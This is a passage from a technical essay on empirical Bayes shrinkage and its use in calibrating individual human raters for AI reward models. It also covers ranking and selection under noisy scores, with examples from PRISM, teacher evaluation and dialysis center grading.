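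Brown's 1966 theorem also covers other losses, including the sum of absolute errors and the largest error. Johnstone mentions two losses it doesn't cover, one rater's squared error and the square of the sum of the signed errors. The second applies when someone needs only the raters' average, for a common verdict. If the raters have equal noise, the proof for one rater also works for that average, so no rule dominates the plain average of the raw scores. The table assumes at least three raters with equal noise.

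| Loss | Does some rule dominate the raw estimates? |
|---|---|
| Sum of squared errors | Yes |
| Sum of absolute errors | Yes |
| Largest error of any rater | Yes |
| Weighted squared errors, ratios of weights limited | Yes |
| Weighted squared errors, any nonnegative weights | No |
| One rater's squared error | No |
| Squared error of the raters' average | No |

Concern for the worst-off rater can leave room for shrinkage or rule it out, depending on how the worst-off rater is defined. The result for the largest error, which leaves room for shrinkage, defines the worst-off as whoever has the largest error each time the raters give their scores, and averages that error over the noise. One could instead define the worst-off as whoever the rule treats worst on average, by computing each rater's risk first and then taking the highest. Under the raw estimates, every rater's risk is $V$. A rule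 that kept the highest risk at or below $V$ at every truth would be safe for each rater, so it could only be the raw estimates.

People who agree on equal weights may still disagree about how steeply the loss should rise with the error. Brown and Hwang, in *Universal Domination and Stochastic Domination*, consider all losses that never fall as the overall distance between the estimates and the true values grows. With equal noise variances, no single rule improves on the raw estimates for all these losses, however many raters there are. Hwang found that some versions of James–Stein do so for a slightly smaller class.

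An admissibility argument can show that a group of raters gives something up by keeping the raw estimates, but only if the raters agree that a large enough gain to the others can outweigh one rater's loss. They can set the required ratio of gain to loss as high as they like, provided it is finite. Whether to accept any such ratio is a moral question, and a rater who refuses has made no statistical error.

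## Which raters may be pooled, and what trials on AI feedback show

A rater who accepts some ratio of gain to loss has agreed to let other raters' data affect their estimate, but hasn't agreed on which raters. In *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, Efron describes the method as learning from the experience of others, which he says always raises the question "Which others?" The choice of pool sets the target each estimate moves toward and the spread that controls how far it moves, so it also determines which raters count as unusual.

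### Group means and regression lines

The argument for applying one rule to all raters assumed that they are exchangeable. Greenshtein and Ritov split this assumption into two conditions. The order in which the raters are listed must carry no information, and two raters with the same true value must have readings with the same distribution. A list sorted by profession fails the first condition if people in the same profession think alike. Raters who give different numbers of ratings fail the second.

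Splitting the pool into ever smaller groups would always lower the average error if the developer knew the distribution of true values in each group, but small groups contain too little data to estimate it.

The alternative is to keep everyone in one pool but give each rater a personal target. The developer predicts each rater's value from something known about the rater, subtracts the prediction from the reading, shrinks what is left toward zero, and adds the prediction back. Fay and Herriot used this method in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places. When the predictions $m_i$ come from a straight line fitted to the readings, the James–Stein estimate becomes

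$$\hat\theta_i = m_i + \left(1-\frac{(n-4)V}{S}\right)(X_i-m_i), \qquad S=\sum_{j=1}^n (X_j-m_j)^2$$

A line has two coefficients where a mean has one, so $n-4$ replaces $n-3$.

Efron's example uses kidney function scores from 157 healthy volunteers. The scores fall with age. The only 55-year-old scored −0.01, while the fitted line predicts −1.46 at that age. With $V=1$ and $S=503$, the rule removes 153/503, or 30%, of the gap and estimates −0.45. For a 55-year-old who hasn't been tested, the estimate would be the line's prediction.

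In the warfarin example, profession can replace age as the predictor. The two pharmacists then have a target of 15 and the laypeople a target of 80, and all ten raters help estimate the spread around these targets. The squared distances from the targets add up to only 350. If everyone gave one score with a noise variance of 400, noise alone would produce a much larger sum, so the rule with a nonnegative factor estimates 15 for both pharmacists and 80 for every layperson. Shrinking toward the overall average put the pharmacists at 32 and 39. As with any target, the developer has to choose the predictor before seeing the scores.

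### When the number of ratings predicts the rating

Ordinary shrinkage moves all raters' estimates toward the same target, and moves the estimates for raters with few ratings further. This assumes that the number of ratings is unrelated to the rater's true value. Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, calls this assumption prior independence and shows that it fails in data on American neighborhoods.

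The data are estimates of how well children from low-income families do as adults, depending on where they grew up. One measure is the chance that a Black child whose parents are at the 25th percentile of income will reach the top fifth. Neighborhoods with few such children have noisy estimates and tend to be richer places where those children do better. Ordinary shrinkage moves the noisy estimates furthest toward the overall mean, which is too low for these neighborhoods, so it systematically underestimates how well those children do there.

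Chen's remedy is to let both the target and the spread depend on the standard error $\sigma_i$:

$$\theta_i = m(\sigma_i) + s(\sigma_i)\,u_i$$

Here $u_i$ has the same distribution for every case, and the method estimates the functions $m$ and $s$ from the data. In simulations based on 15 measures of mobility, it achieved over 90% of the possible reduction in squared error. Ordinary shrinkage achieved 70% on average and as little as 40% on some measures.

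Human feedback could easily have the same problem. People who press a feedback button only when an answer annoys them will leave few ratings, most of them low. In the earlier example, with prolific raters at 60 and occasional ones at 40, ordinary shrinkage shifted the common verdict and also put the occasional raters' own estimates at 48 on average, 8 points too high. Chen's method would shrink the two groups' estimates toward 60 and 40 respectively, which removes the bias. A developer can check for the problem by plotting raw estimates against the number of ratings.

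### Equal scores, unequal estimates

Educational testing has its own version of the question about pools. In the 1920s, the psychologist Truman Kelley proposed estimating a student's true score from the observed score $X$ and the mean $M$ of the student's group:

$$\hat T = \rho X + (1-\rho)M$$

The *reliability* $\rho$ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between students. It equals $\tau^2/(\tau^2+V)$, so Kelley's formula is the same as the Bayes rule from the earlier sections.

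Suppose two groups take an admissions test. Their true scores average 60 and 40, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group, and the noise variance is 25, so the reliability within each group is 0.8. One applicant from each group scores 70. Kelley's formula estimates a true score of 68 for the applicant from the higher-scoring group and 64 for the other, so a cutoff of 65 on these estimates admits only the first.

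A defender of the formula can say that the estimates are correct on average. Among members of the lower-scoring group who score 70, the mean true score is 64. Shrinking each score toward its group's mean also reduces the average squared error from 25 for the raw scores to 20, while shrinking every score toward the overall mean of 50 reduces it only to 22.2.

The rejected applicant can answer that the test was supposed to measure applicants, not the company they come from. If the applicant's true score is 70, the formula's estimates will average 64 however often they take the test, while those for an equally able applicant from the other group will average 68. Both sides have the numbers right. As long as the test is noisy and the group means differ, no formula can give equal estimates for equal scores and also be correct on average within each group. A more reliable test reduces the conflict.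 If the noise variance fell to 2.5, the gap between the two applicants would shrink from 4 points to half a point.

The same dispute can arise among raters. Separate targets worked well for the two pharmacists, but raters who disagree with their own group are most at risk of being poorly estimated. A third pharmacist might see nothing wrong with the chatbot's answer and give it 80. With a variance of 100 within each profession and a noise variance of 400, the rule keeps a fifth of each score's distance from its target. It estimates 28 for this pharmacist and 80 for a layperson who gave the same score.

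A developer might reasonably use profession as a target for questions about drugs but refuse to use sex or nationality. How much accuracy the developer loses by refusing depends on how much those traits help to predict ratings, which a trial can measure.

### A correction for each rater's scale

The most direct trial of shrinkage on AI feedback is the one by Raj, whose method, PEBS, stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. It starts from a reward model trained on everybody's comparisons and leaves that model alone. It then learns how each rater converts the model's scores into their own. If $\hat r(x_{ji})$ is the reward model's score for the $i$th answer that rater $j$ saw, the rater's score is

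$$s_{ji} = \alpha_j\,\hat r(x_{ji}) + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ji}$$

The slope $\alpha_j$ measures how strongly the rater's scores respond to a change in the model's score, and the offset $\beta_j$ is the rater's baseline. A rater who stretches the scale has a large slope, and a harsh one has a low offset. The method has five steps:

1. Fit a separate line to each rater's scores by least squares.
2. Calculate the noise variance of each slope, $V_j = \sigma^2/\left(n_j\operatorname{Var}_j(\hat r)\right)$, where $n_j$ is the number of ratings and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of single ratings around the line.
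3. Estimate the variance $\tau^2$ of the true slopes by subtracting the average $V_j$ from the variance of the fitted slopes. If the result is negative, use zero.
4. Average the fitted slopes, weighting each by $1/V_j$, to get the common slope $\alpha_{\text{pop}}$.
5. Move each fitted slope toward the common one:

$$\hat\alpha_j = \omega_j\,\hat\alpha_j^{\text{fit}} + (1-\omega_j)\,\alpha_{\text{pop}}, \qquad \omega_j=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j}$$

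The same steps apply to the offsets, with their own variances. On PRISM, Raj estimated $\tau^2$ as 26.2 for slopes and 115.7 for offsets, and $\sigma$ as 23.5 points. The table shows what these figures imply for raters with different amounts of data, assuming the reward model's scores for each rater's answers have a variance of 1.

| Ratings from the rater | Weight on own offset | Weight on own slope |
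|---|---|---|
| 6 | 56% | 22% |
| 20 | 81% | 49% |
| 100 | 95% | 83% |

So PEBS heavily shrinks the estimates for raters who gave few ratings and barely changes those for raters who gave many. Raj warns that this could affect underrepresented groups most if their members tend to supply fewer ratings. PEBS also shrinks everyone's estimates toward the same target, which relies on the assumption that Chen found to fail.

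For the main test, Raj trained a reward model built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, using 26,876 PRISM comparisons. It correctly predicted 64% of the choices made by people outside its training data. Raj then fitted lines for the 1,394 raters who had scored at least six answers, repeatedly holding out a fifth of each rater's scores and predicting them from the rest. Errors are root mean squared errors on PRISM's scale of roughly 0 to 100.

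| Method | Error | Change from shared calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model without calibration | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One shared calibration | 25.52 | |
| Separate fit for each rater | 23.73 | −7.0% |
| Separate fits with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from fitting each rater separately, which lowers the error by 1.79 points. Shrinkage lowers it by another 0.40. Shrunken offsets alone cut the error by 7.5%, while shrunken slopes alone cut it by 0.7%. The offsets still helped when Raj scrambled the reward model's scores. The method mostly learns which raters are generous and which are harsh. On the PluriHarms ratings of harmful requests, however, using only offsets or only slopes made predictions worse than the shared calibration, and only using both improved them.

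The gain was smaller in harder tests. It was 7.6% when Raj predicted each rater's latest scores from the earlier ones, and 5.9% when the held-out scores came from conversations that weren't in the training data. The 5.9% figure is probably the best guide for a developer who wants to predict scores in new conversations.

### Too few ratings and the wrong kind of ratings

When a person has given no ratings, PEBS uses the shared calibration. With about three ratings per person, it does worse than the shared calibration, but once it has five, it does better. Raj therefore recommends waiting for the fifth rating before switching to PEBS. Separate fits need about 20 ratings per person to match the shared calibration.

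Raj attributes the failure to the trade-off between bias and variance in the weight $\omega_j$, but that can't be the whole explanation. If the model is right and its variances are known, the average squared error in an offset or slope is $\tau^2V/(\tau^2+V)$ with shrinkage and $\tau^2$ with the shared calibration, so shrinkage should have the lower error with any number of ratings. Errors in the estimated variances are a more likely cause. If the reward model gave similar scores to all three of a rater's answers, the fitted slope can be far off, and a few such slopes can distort the estimate of $\tau^2$ used for every rater.

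With many raters, estimating $\tau^2$ adds little error. In simulations with 1,394 raters and realistic amounts of data, it raised the squared-error risk by only about 0.2% compared with using the true variance.

Raj also offers a way to forecast the gain from a small pilot study. Compared with the shared calibration, the expected saving in a rater's mean squared error is

$$\tau_\beta^2\,\omega_\beta + \tau_\alpha^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat r)\,\omega_\alpha$$

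where the subscripts refer to offsets and slopes. With the PRISM variances and the weights from the table for 20 ratings, the saving is 93 + 13 = 106. Subtracting that from the square of 25.52 gives an error of 23.35, very close to the measured 23.33. Raj's own forecasts were within 0.2 percentage points of the measured gain on four datasets, including PRISM.

On a fifth dataset, MultiPref, the forecast gain was 18.0% and the actual gain was 0.5%. Its raters gave preferences on a five-point scale instead of continuous scores, and Raj concludes that the bell-curve model doesn't fit such data. A developer with five-point ratings would need to test the method on held-out ratings before relying on it.

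The reward model can also cause problems. In one experiment, Raj treated five qualities of an answer, such as helpfulness and coherence, as if they were five raters. This reduced the error by 18% with a Qwen model, but with a Llama model trained to score coherence, the error on coherence rose by 171%. The Llama model's scores had bunched together, which leaves little variation for fitting a line.

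### Who gained and who lost

PEBS predicted 1,002 of the 1,394 PRISM raters (71.9%) better than the shared calibration did, and the other 392 worse. Raj presents the second group as the usual drawback of shrinkage, which works for most raters but not for the rare one who really is extreme. But the shared calibration ignores individual differences altogether, so extreme raters have the most to gain from a method that replaces it.

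The offsets show who should lose. Let $d$ be the distance between a rater's true offset and the average one. The shared calibration has a squared error of $d^2$, and shrinkage has a risk of $\omega^2V+(1-\omega)^2d^2$. Shrinkage is worse when

$$d^2 < \frac{\tau^2V}{\tau^2+2V}$$

so the losers are the raters closest to the average, for whom the shared offset was already about right and a personal one adds noise. The raters who lose compared with their own separate fit are at the other extreme, beyond the harm threshold $d^2 > 2\tau^2+V$ derived earlier. With the PRISM variances, 20 ratings each and a bell curve of true offsets, the calculation gives three groups.

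| Distance from the average offset | Share of raters | Best of the three methods on average |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 4.3 points | 31% | Shared calibration |
| 4.3 to 16 points | 55% | Shrinkage |
| More than 16 points | 13% | Separate fit |

The predicted 31% is close to Raj's 28.1%, although the real count also reflects the slopes, different numbers of ratings and luck in the held-out scores. So the 392 raters are probably mostly ordinary people, and they aren't good evidence about what shrinkage does to a minority.

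Shrinkage gave better predictions than separate fits for 77.3% of raters. Extreme raters should be overrepresented among the rest, along with some for whom shrinkage did worse by chance. Raj doesn't report how unusual these raters were, and recommends auditing minority raters when a decision depends on extreme views.

Raj also tested whether demographic traits could replace individual corrections. Of age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English, only gender had a statistically reliable link, and only to the offset, explaining 1.8% of its variance. If the two groups are equal in size, their average offsets differ by about 3 points. Since a rater with 20 ratings keeps 81% of their own offset, giving men and women separate targets would separate their estimates by only about 0.6 points. At least for how people use this scale, a developer can avoid Kelley's dispute by ignoring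 gender and lose almost no accuracy.

### Why each rater's ranking stays the same

If the reward model scores one answer above another, then for any positive slope

$$\alpha_j\hat r(y)+\beta_j > \alpha_j\hat r(y')+\beta_j$$

The correction can change the size of the gap between two answers but not their order, so PEBS can't predict a rater's choices any better than the uncorrected model. On PRISM, accuracy on pairs was 68.34% both with the shared calibration and with PEBS. Shrinkage can leave a rater with a negative slope, which would reverse all of that rater's preferences. This happened for one of the 1,394 raters and didn't change the result.

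Suppose a reward model trained mostly on laypeople gives the warm, dangerous answer about warfarin a score of 2 and a blunt warning a score of 1. For a pharmacist with a slope of 5 and an offset of 5, PEBS predicts scores of 15 and 10. The 15 may be right, but the pharmacist would give the warning 90. PEBS accounts for the pharmacist's harshness but not for the fact that the pharmacist looks for something different in an answer.

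The size of the gaps can still matter, because common training methods use it. The corrected scores reduced the average Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs by 5.7%. The median change was close to zero, and a minority of raters with unusual offsets accounted for the gain. In a reinforcement learning test, the uncorrected reward collapsed once the system had moved far enough from its starting point, but the corrected reward did not.

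Raj also used corrected scores to relabel comparisons and trained new models on the relabeled data. This raised accuracy for unseen people by 8.8 percentage points with one model and 12.9 with another. When the slopes are positive, correcting the scores doesn't change the order of any two answers from the same rater, so the individual corrections aren't an obvious source of the improvement.

### Predicting each rater's choices

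Other methods try to learn what each rater wants. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams had to predict the label each rater gave to each text.

| Dataset | Raters | Error when always predicting the most frequent label | Best system's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 31.6% | 28.9% |
| Sarcasm, 1 to 6 | 872 | 23.9% of the scale | 15.6% of the scale |
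| Paraphrase, −5 to 5 | 4 | 36.2% of the scale | 8.0% of the scale |
| Logical inference, three labels | 4 | 34.5% | 12.4% |

The best systems did very well on the two datasets with only four raters, each of whom had labeled hundreds of items and written explanations that the systems could use. On the irony dataset, which had 506 raters, only the winning team did significantly better than always giving the same answer. That team put as many of a rater's past labels as possible into a language model's prompt, which greatly improved its predictions. Adding demographic details made almost no difference. Another team's smaller model did predict better when given raters' nationality and ethnicity, so not all the evidence is against demographic targets.

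All the raters in the final test had appeared in the training data, but a developer usually has to deal with new users. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) report more discouraging results for new users in *Personalized RewardBench*. They took one question from each of 2,830 people, along with a list of what that person wanted the answer to cover. A language model wrote one answer that covered those points and another that avoided them. Reward models then had to pick the answer meant for the person without seeing the list.

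The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic, with no information about the person, and 98% to 99% of the time when it had the list. Reward models designed for personalization and built on an 8-billion-parameter model scored between 49% and 68%, or at most 71% with a profile of the user. A general reward model with 7 billion parameters scored between 66% and 75%, so size alone doesn't explain the personalized models' lower scores.

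Some of the general models' success is unrelated to personal taste, because human judges rated the intended answers 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others 4.3 to 4.6. Adding a person's raw history to the prompt made general models less accurate, but first turning it into a list of the person's likely wishes restored their accuracy and often improved it.

### Pooling with similar raters

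*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing Efron's question. Its reward model reads three of a user's past choices, writes a description of the user and a scoring guide, and then scores new answers. It can do this several times and average the results. It also sorts users into 50 groups by inferred preferences and can score an answer from the viewpoint of similar users in the same group. On PRISM, results depended heavily on the mix of viewpoints.

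| Viewpoints used | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 8 similar users only | 57.7% |
| The user, once | 65.3% |
| The user, 16 times | 66.7% |
| The user, 16 times, and 8 similar users | 68.1% |
| The user, 16 times, and 16 similar users | 64.6% |

Similar users' scores are a poor substitute for the user's own, but adding scores from a few similar users improves the predictions. Going from eight similar users to sixteen made the predictions worse than using none, presumably because the additional eight are less similar. The formula gives the user's scores and the other users' scores equal weight, regardless of how much data the user has supplied. A weight like $\omega_j$, which rises with the amount of the user's data, might do better.

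In a related comparison in Raj's paper, an adaptation of P-GenRM with a separate calibration for each group cut the error in predicting scores in unseen conversations by 8.1%, while PEBS cut it by 5.9%. This is a single comparison on one dataset, but it suggests that PRISM's raters aren't exchangeable and that groups based on their past ratings make better targets than the overall average.

Neither method can learn a preference that raters never had the chance to express. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared the answers they liked with those that 21 language models gave. The models' answers in English clustered around secular values and individual self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. Only 15% of sets of four answers sampled in the usual way contained one that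 reflected traditional values. Someone who would prefer such an answer usually has to choose among four that don't reflect those values, so their choices will look much like everyone else's.

The same problem affects PRISM. Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge choose between PRISM's answers according to one value at a time, then trained models on those choices. The models hardly changed. When they instead had one language model write four answers reflecting diverse values, the fine-tuned models beat their originals about 70% to 90% of the time, compared with close to half with PRISM's answers. They then used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. The median rater contributed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, so a developer would have more data from each person and less need to borrow data from other raters.

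### Whether unusual raters gain too

A method with the best average could still be worse for unusual raters, and the main results of these trials mostly can't rule that out. The 2025 competition averaged errors over texts. On the irony data, always predicting the most common label gives an error of 31.6%, but the error would be 80% for a rater who chose the other label 80% of the time. A small improvement in the average may not have helped that rater. Personalized RewardBench has one question per person, which is too few to measure anyone's accuracy. The Community Alignment experiments compare success across values and don't break it down by rater.

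Zhang and colleagues report P-GenRM's accuracy on PRISM by group, with groups ranging from 18 to 930 comparisons. Weighting the groups equally gives 65.2%, almost the same as the 65.3% over all comparisons, so high accuracy on the large groups doesn't explain the model's overall accuracy. A shared Bradley–Terry model built on a much larger language model drops from 63.4% to 60.6% under the same equal weighting. This is the best available evidence that a personalized method can be more accurate than a shared model both on average and for small groups, although the groups were defined by P-GenRM's own descriptions of users.

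P-GenRM's accuracy ranged from 58% in the worst group to 75% in the best, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.7 points for groups of the median size (105 comparisons), so the spread is not evidence that the method truly fails any group. Zhang and colleagues report only averages for the rival methods, so the methods can't be compared on the worst-off group. The figures also don't show how well P-GenRM works for a person who is unusual within their group, like the pharmacist who saw nothing wrong with the chatbot's answer.

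A dataset like Community Alignment has enough data per person for a better test. The developer could divide each rater's comparisons into three parts, using one to measure how unusual the rater is, another to fit the competing methods, and the third to score those methods. The first two parts must be separate. Otherwise many raters would seem unusual only by luck, as Thurman Munson did from his early results, and shrinkage would look better for unusual people than it is.

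## Ranking and selecting: how the loss changes who comes out on top

A developer who has estimated every rater's quality may only want a list: the least reliable raters to drop, the best ones for hard cases, or the AI models that rank highest in people's votes. Making the estimates as accurate as possible and then sorting them is the obvious method, and it works if all the data are equally precise. Shrinkage doesn't change the order in that case, because it moves every score by the same fraction of its distance from a common target. If some scores are noisier than others, the order depends on what the list is for.

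### Two raters, three rankings

Suppose a developer tests raters' skill on a scale from 0 to 100 and wants to select the best tenth. True skill follows a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so the best tenth have a true skill above 62.8. A veteran who has taken many tests scores 60, with a noise standard deviation of 5. A newcomer who has taken fewer scores 64, with a noise standard deviation of 10.

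Bayes's rule moves each score toward 50, keeping 80% of the veteran's distance from 50 and half of the newcomer's. The result is the *posterior mean*, the expected skill given the score. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 4.5 points for the veteran and 7.1 for the newcomer. The *posterior tail probability* is the chance that the rater's true skill is above the cutoff.

| Criterion | Veteran | Newcomer | Who ranks higher |
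|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 60 | 64 | Newcomer |
| Posterior mean | 58 | 57 | Veteran |
| Chance of being in the best tenth | 14% | 21% | Newcomer |

A developer whose benefit is proportional to the selected raters' skill should rank raters by posterior mean, because the expected total skill of a list is the sum of its posterior means. A developer who wants the list to include as many of the best tenth as possible should rank them by tail probability, the probability that a rater is in that tenth. The newcomer is probably slightly less skilled, but the developer knows less about their skill, which leaves a greater chance that it is exceptional.

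Uncertainty can also count against the newcomer. If the veteran scored 70 and the newcomer 74, their posterior means would be 66 and 62, and their chances of being in the best tenth would be 76% and 45%. The veteran would rank higher by both criteria. The newcomer would rank higher only by raw score, which isn't adjusted for noise.

### A limit on places and a limit on false selections

Gu and Koenker (2023), in *Invidious Comparisons*, treat selection as a compound decision problem of the kind Robbins studied. Their method has four steps:

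1. Collect a noisy score $Y_i$ for each party, with a noise standard deviation $\sigma_i$ that may differ from one party to the next.
2. Estimate the distribution $G$ of true merit, by finding the distribution that makes all the scores together most probable. The best fit puts all its probability on a few points, which Gu and Koenker then smooth slightly.
3. Choose the share $\alpha$ of parties to look for, find the cutoff $\theta_\alpha$ that a share $\alpha$ of the estimated distribution exceeds, and calculate each party's tail probability

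$$v_i = P(\theta_i \ge \theta_\alpha \mid Y_i, \sigma_i)$$

4. Select parties in order of $v_i$, starting with the highest. Stop when the list contains a share $\alpha$ of all parties, or when adding another would raise the average of $1-v_i$ on the list above a limit $\gamma$.

The average of $1-v_i$ over the list estimates the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of the list that doesn't belong there. If the three highest tail probabilities $v_i$ are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the estimate is 15% for a list of two and 23% for a list of three. With a 20% limit, the developer stops at two, even if there are places left.

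Among all rules that respect both limits, this one misses the fewest deserving parties when $G$ is known. Gu and Koenker prove that with many parties, the version with an estimated $G$ does about as well. For known noise levels, they assume that merit is unrelated to noise, which Chen found to be false for American neighborhoods. They also give a version for estimated noise levels that doesn't need this assumption.

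The second limit is necessary because selection often picks the wrong parties, even if the developer knows $G$ exactly. When merit follows a bell curve and has the same variance as the noise, 53% of the parties selected as the best tenth don't belong there. When merit has five times the variance of the noise, 30% don't.

Evidence that someone is above average is also different from evidence that they are among the best. In one of Gu and Koenker's examples, 85% of parties have a merit of −1, 10% have 0.5 and 5% have 5, and the noise varies widely. With the same 10% limit on false selections, ranking by the probability that merit exceeds zero finds 39% of the top group, while ranking by the tail probability finds 69%. The first ranking favors parties whose merit is slightly but reliably positive.

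Gu and Koenker also simulated 10,000 teachers, using a distribution of teacher quality estimated from Los Angeles test scores. The task was to find the least effective 5%, whose jobs some policy proposals would put at risk.

| Ranking criterion | Limit on false selections | Share of the worst 5% found | False share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail probability, $G$ known | 5% | 55% | 5% |
| Posterior mean, $G$ known | 5% | 52% | 5% |
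| Tail probability, $G$ estimated | 5% | 52% | 4% |
| James–Stein-type shrinkage | 5% | 42% | 3% |
| James–Stein-type shrinkage | None | 80% | 21% |
| P-value | None | 54% | 47% |

Ranking by the posterior mean instead of the tail probability loses only three percentage points here. The limit on false selections, which sets how many wrongful dismissals to tolerate, makes a much larger difference. Without it, shrinkage finds nearly twice as many of the worst teachers, but a fifth of the teachers it selects don't belong on the list.

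### Dialysis centers

Gu and Koenker applied the method to 3,230 American dialysis centers, which treat people with kidney failure. They measured a center's merit by the ratio of deaths among its patients to the number expected from the patients' characteristics. This ratio is noisier for small centers, because a few deaths can change it a lot.

The official rating system gives its top grade to 22% of centers, or 711 centers. Using data from 2004 to 2006, Gu and Koenker estimated that 43% of the centers chosen would not truly be in the best 22% if all 711 places were filled by raw score or by James–Stein shrinkage. With a 20% limit on false selections, the tail-probability rule filled only 230 places.

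These figures imply that the full list contains about 405 deserving centers and 306 undeserving ones, and the short list about 184 and 46. The limit removes about 260 undeserved top grades, but also about 220 deserved ones. The stricter rule helps someone choosing a center from the list, but not a good center that loses its grade.

The ranking criterion again makes little difference. An estimated 54% of the centers selected as the worst 4% by raw scores don't belong there, compared with 52% for tail probabilities. Only 44% of centers with the top grade keep it in the next three-year period, and 45% of those with the lowest grade rise to the middle grade or higher. Some of these changes may be real, but with data this noisy, many are probably due to chance.

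### A guarantee for each ranked party

A 5% limit on false selections protects the quality of the list as a whole, but a teacher who faces dismissal wants protection against being on it wrongly. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2022) argue in their *Comment on "Invidious Comparisons"* that decisions with serious consequences call for a limit on the *familywise error rate*, the probability that the list contains even one false selection. A school district could then say in its defense that, with high probability, it had fired no teacher incorrectly.

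The false discovery rate doesn't support such a statement, because it limits only the expected share of dismissals that are wrongful. If that limit is 5%, the chance that more than half of the dismissals are wrongful could be as high as 10%, and the chance that more than a tenth are wrongful could be as high as 50%. Mogstad and colleagues get these bounds from Markov's inequality. If the expected share is at most $\gamma$, the probability that the actual share exceeds $c$ is at most $\gamma/c$.

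Mogstad and colleagues also object to what Gu and Koenker average over. Gu and Koenker's limit on the false share holds on average over both the noise in the scores and the merits that teachers might have had, so the false share could be much higher for the merits that these teachers actually have. Mogstad and colleagues treat each teacher's merit as fixed and require the guarantee to hold whatever that merit is. An unusual rater could make the same complaint about Morris's guarantee for shrinkage.

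Their own method compares all pairs of parties and adjusts for the number of comparisons. To find the top ten of 100, it builds a set that contains all of the bottom 90 with, say, 95% probability, and selects only the parties outside that set.

Mogstad and colleagues compared their method with Gu and Koenker's on the 100 most populous commuting zones in the United States, looking for the ten where children from poor families have the best prospects. Their method selected five: San Francisco, Salt Lake City, Honolulu, Boston and Minneapolis. Gu and Koenker's rule, with a 5% limit on false selections and no limit on the number of places selected, chose eleven. Mogstad and colleagues think a family deciding where to move would find the shorter list more relevant. But a family loses little by moving to the eleventh-best city instead of the tenth, so it might do better to ignore both lists and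 choose the city with the highest posterior mean. The stricter guarantee is much easier to justify for teachers, who can lose their jobs because of a single error.

In their *Reply*, Gu and Koenker (2023) repeated the comparison for the 100 most populous counties, using noisier estimates that try to isolate the effect of a place on the children who move there. Bucks has the second-highest raw estimate, 0.348, and Macomb's is almost the same at 0.347, but the standard error is 0.176 for Bucks and 0.109 for Macomb. Given the estimated distribution, Macomb's true value is probably near 0.4, while Bucks's is more likely near zero. The tail-probability rule selects Macomb even with a 5% limit on false selections, but doesn't select Bucks even with a 30% limit.

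With the 30% limit, Gu and Koenker's rule selects four counties. The method of Mogstad and colleagues selects none, because it can't exclude any rank from 1 to 100 for any county. A guarantee for each party can therefore produce an empty list, which doesn't help someone who has to choose a county anyway. Gu and Koenker concede that the stricter standard may be preferable when the stakes are high, as in teacher evaluation, though it will miss more of the parties that should be selected.

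Hirano (2023) and Kline (2023) also published comments, each titled *A Comment on "Invidious Comparisons"*. Hirano raised questions about classical decision theory. Gu and Koenker agree that it would be better to define the loss in terms of explicit actions, but note that losses are hard to elicit. Kline questioned how they interpret rules based on seemingly arbitrary values of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. Gu and Koenker reply that such limits should reflect how serious different mistakes are relative to each other. For example, the number of firms to prosecute for discrimination should depend on how severe the discrimination is and how precisely it has been measured, and relative rankings should be considered only afterward.

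They also ask why a compound loss should count every party's error equally, and answer, "why not?" They suggest that if nothing in the model distinguishes the parties, the loss shouldn't either. That is reasonable when nothing else is known, but a developer or regulator often knows more. A wrong grade for a dialysis center with 300 patients misleads more people than a wrong grade for one with 30, even if the two centers' scores are statistically interchangeable.

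### Estimates, ranks and the overall spread

Nan Laird (2019), commenting on Efron's paper about the oracle, wrote that she "cannot get excited" about average squared error. With death rates, cure rates or measures of hospital performance, she finds that people care more about the extremes, the order, or which ones fall beyond some threshold. Her example is 13 trials that each compared a new surgical or anesthetic treatment with a standard one. The estimated distribution had three points: a cure rate 5 percentage points worse, with a probability of 45%; 4 points better, with 50%; and 21 points better, with 6%. For the researchers, the useful result was that most innovations change little and a few are big improvements, and they didn't need an accurate estimate for each trial to learn this.

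Shrinkage can hide such exceptional cases. Suppose that raters' true values have a mean of 50 and a variance of 100, and the noise variance is also 100. The raw scores have a variance of 200, so they are too spread out. The posterior means have a variance of 50, so they are too close together. Ten percent of raters have true values above 62.8, but 18% of the raw scores and only 3.5% of the posterior means are above it. A developer counting raters with extreme views would therefore find too many using the raw scores and too few using the posterior means.

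Wei Shen and Thomas Louis proposed *triple-goal estimates* in 1998 for users who want good individual estimates, good ranks and an accurate overall spread from one set of numbers. Their method first estimates the distribution of the true values by averaging all the raters' posterior distributions. It then takes as many evenly spaced percentiles from this distribution as there are raters, and assigns them in order of the raters' expected ranks, from lowest to highest.

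In the example, with a large pool, this amounts to keeping 71% of each score's distance from 50, compared with 50% for the posterior mean. The estimates have the correct variance, since half of 200 is 100. Their average squared error is 59, compared with 50 for the posterior means and 100 for the raw scores. A developer loses a modest amount of accuracy but gets estimates whose spread matches how much raters really differ. Unusual raters' estimates are also less distorted, although the method doesn't limit how far any one estimate can move.

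### Grades that allow ties

A ranking can also leave two parties unordered when the evidence doesn't distinguish them. In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2024) grade large American employers by how differently they treat applicants with distinctively Black and distinctively white names. They use data from an experiment that sent about 84,000 fictitious applications to 108 firms and recorded which applicants the firms contacted.

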